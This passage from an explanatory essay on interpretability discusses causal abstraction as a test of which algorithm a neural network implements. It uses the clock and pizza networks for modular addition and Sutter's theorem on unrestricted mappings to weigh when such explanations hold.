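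*τ*(Run(*L*ᵢ)) = Run(*H*_ω(i)).

*L*ᵢ is the network after an intervention *i*, and *H*_ω(i) is the algorithm after the corresponding intervention. The function *τ* translates states of the network into values of the algorithm's variables, and *ω* translates interventions on the network into interventions on the algorithm. Intervening on the network and then translating the outcome has to give the same result as making the translated intervention on the algorithm.

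We can test the simple algorithm "find the sum, then report it" on an idealised network with a single 12-hour circle. We run the network on 10 + 3, but before it answers, we replace its intermediate state with the one it would have had for 4 + 5. If we change the sum in the algorithm to 9, it reports 9. A clock network also answers 9, because its new point is at 270 degrees. A pizza network does too, because its new midpoint is at 135 degrees, half of 270. The algorithm therefore passes the test for both networks.

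In real networks, a variable in the algorithm often has no unit or group of units dedicated to it. Suppose two units have activities *u* = *s* + *t* and *v* = *s* − *t*, where *s* and *t* are variables in an algorithm. Neither unit alone represents *s*, but half their sum does. To raise *s* by 2 without changing *t*, an experimenter has to raise both units by 2. Geiger and colleagues report a case like this in a network that had learned to judge whether two pairs of objects were alike, meaning that both pairs matched or neither did. The obvious algorithm checks each pair and compares the results. They found it in the network only after rotating the space of the units' activities, which amounts to taking weighted sums of them.

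### Too many algorithms

Researchers who allow such mappings have to decide what limits to place on them. In 2025 Denis Sutter and colleagues proved that if the mappings are unrestricted, any network that performs a task implements any algorithm for that task. They assumed only that the network is large enough and that its layers lose almost no information. A sufficiently complicated mapping can then recover the inputs from the network's state and compute the algorithm's variables from them. The mapping does the computing, as the trained network did for the worm-driven fly. In 1988 Putnam raised a similar problem for the kind of functional description he had once proposed for pain.

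The same network can therefore pass the test for incompatible algorithms. If the objects in the pairs task are all circles or squares, an algorithm can also get every answer right by comparing the first object with the third and the second with the fourth. The two algorithms take entirely different steps between input and answer. In 2025, Maxime Méloux and colleagues searched for explanations of very small networks that compute logical functions, and found that several different algorithms passed the test for a single network.

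Geiger and colleagues accept Sutter's theorem and still defend causal abstraction as an account of what it is to implement an algorithm. If an experimenter can use the mapping to work out exactly how to change the network to get each result that the algorithm predicts, the mapping provides all the control that Woodward's account of explanation requires. But they deny that every algorithm a network implements explains its behaviour well. People usually also want to know what the network will do with new inputs or after more training, and a contrived mapping is unlikely to help with that.

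The pairs task illustrates their point. Suppose someone shows the network a circle and a square, then a circle and a triangle. The obvious algorithm answers yes because both pairs are mismatched, while the rival answers no because the first and third objects match but the second and fourth do not. The network's answer to a new kind of object would count against at least one of the algorithms, even though both had passed every earlier test. Some evidence also suggests that simple mappings help with prediction. Geiger and colleagues cite a study that used weighted sums to locate an algorithm's variables in language models, then used those variables to predict how the models would do on altered versions of the task.

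This is a good defence, but it makes the test less definite. Most researchers allow only weighted sums. This restriction rules out Sutter's contrived mappings, but it would also miss any variable that a network stores in another way, as small recurrent networks trained to repeat sequences do with symbols. Geiger and colleagues expect the right restriction to vary with the system and the task, so researchers can't choose it until they know something about how the system works.

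### One explanation or two

The clock and pizza networks both fit the algorithm "find the sum, then report it". Adding a variable for how strongly the network favours its answer gives a more detailed algorithm, which explains only one of the two. In the pizza network, this preference weakens as the midpoint moves towards the centre of the circle, whatever the answer, and disappears at the centre. The clock's point stays on the rim whichever numbers it adds, so the distance between the numbers does not affect its preference.

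| Level of description | Clock network | Pizza network | Number of explanations |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it computes | The sum modulo 59 | The same | None, since this only states the capacity |
| Abstract algorithm | Several circles narrow down the answer | The same | One |
| Procedure on each circle | Multiplies coordinates to add the angles | Finds the midpoint and doubles its angle | Two |
| Weights | Particular to each trained network | Particular to each trained network | One for each network |

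The right level of explanation depends on the question. The abstract algorithm explains why both networks need more than one circle, and why doubling the modulus adds only a few more. It can't explain why removing circles makes one network fail on numbers that lie opposite each other but leaves the other network unharmed. The comparison also has to describe capacities and procedures in equal detail, as Bechtel and Mundale argued about brains. The two networks have the same capacity if capacity means only giving the right answer, but their capacities differ, as well as their procedures, if it includes how strongly they favour that answer.

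Even a single network can move from one procedure to another without losing its skill. Huang and colleagues trained small recurrent networks to remember three yes-or-no values, which they stored as eight stable patterns of activity. After a long series of changes that barely affected its outputs, one network no longer had any stable patterns, and its internal activity kept shifting while its answers stayed correct. Other altered networks did as well as the originals on the usual test, but one began to forget when the wait was longer, and another was more likely to lose its memories when the researchers disturbed its activity.
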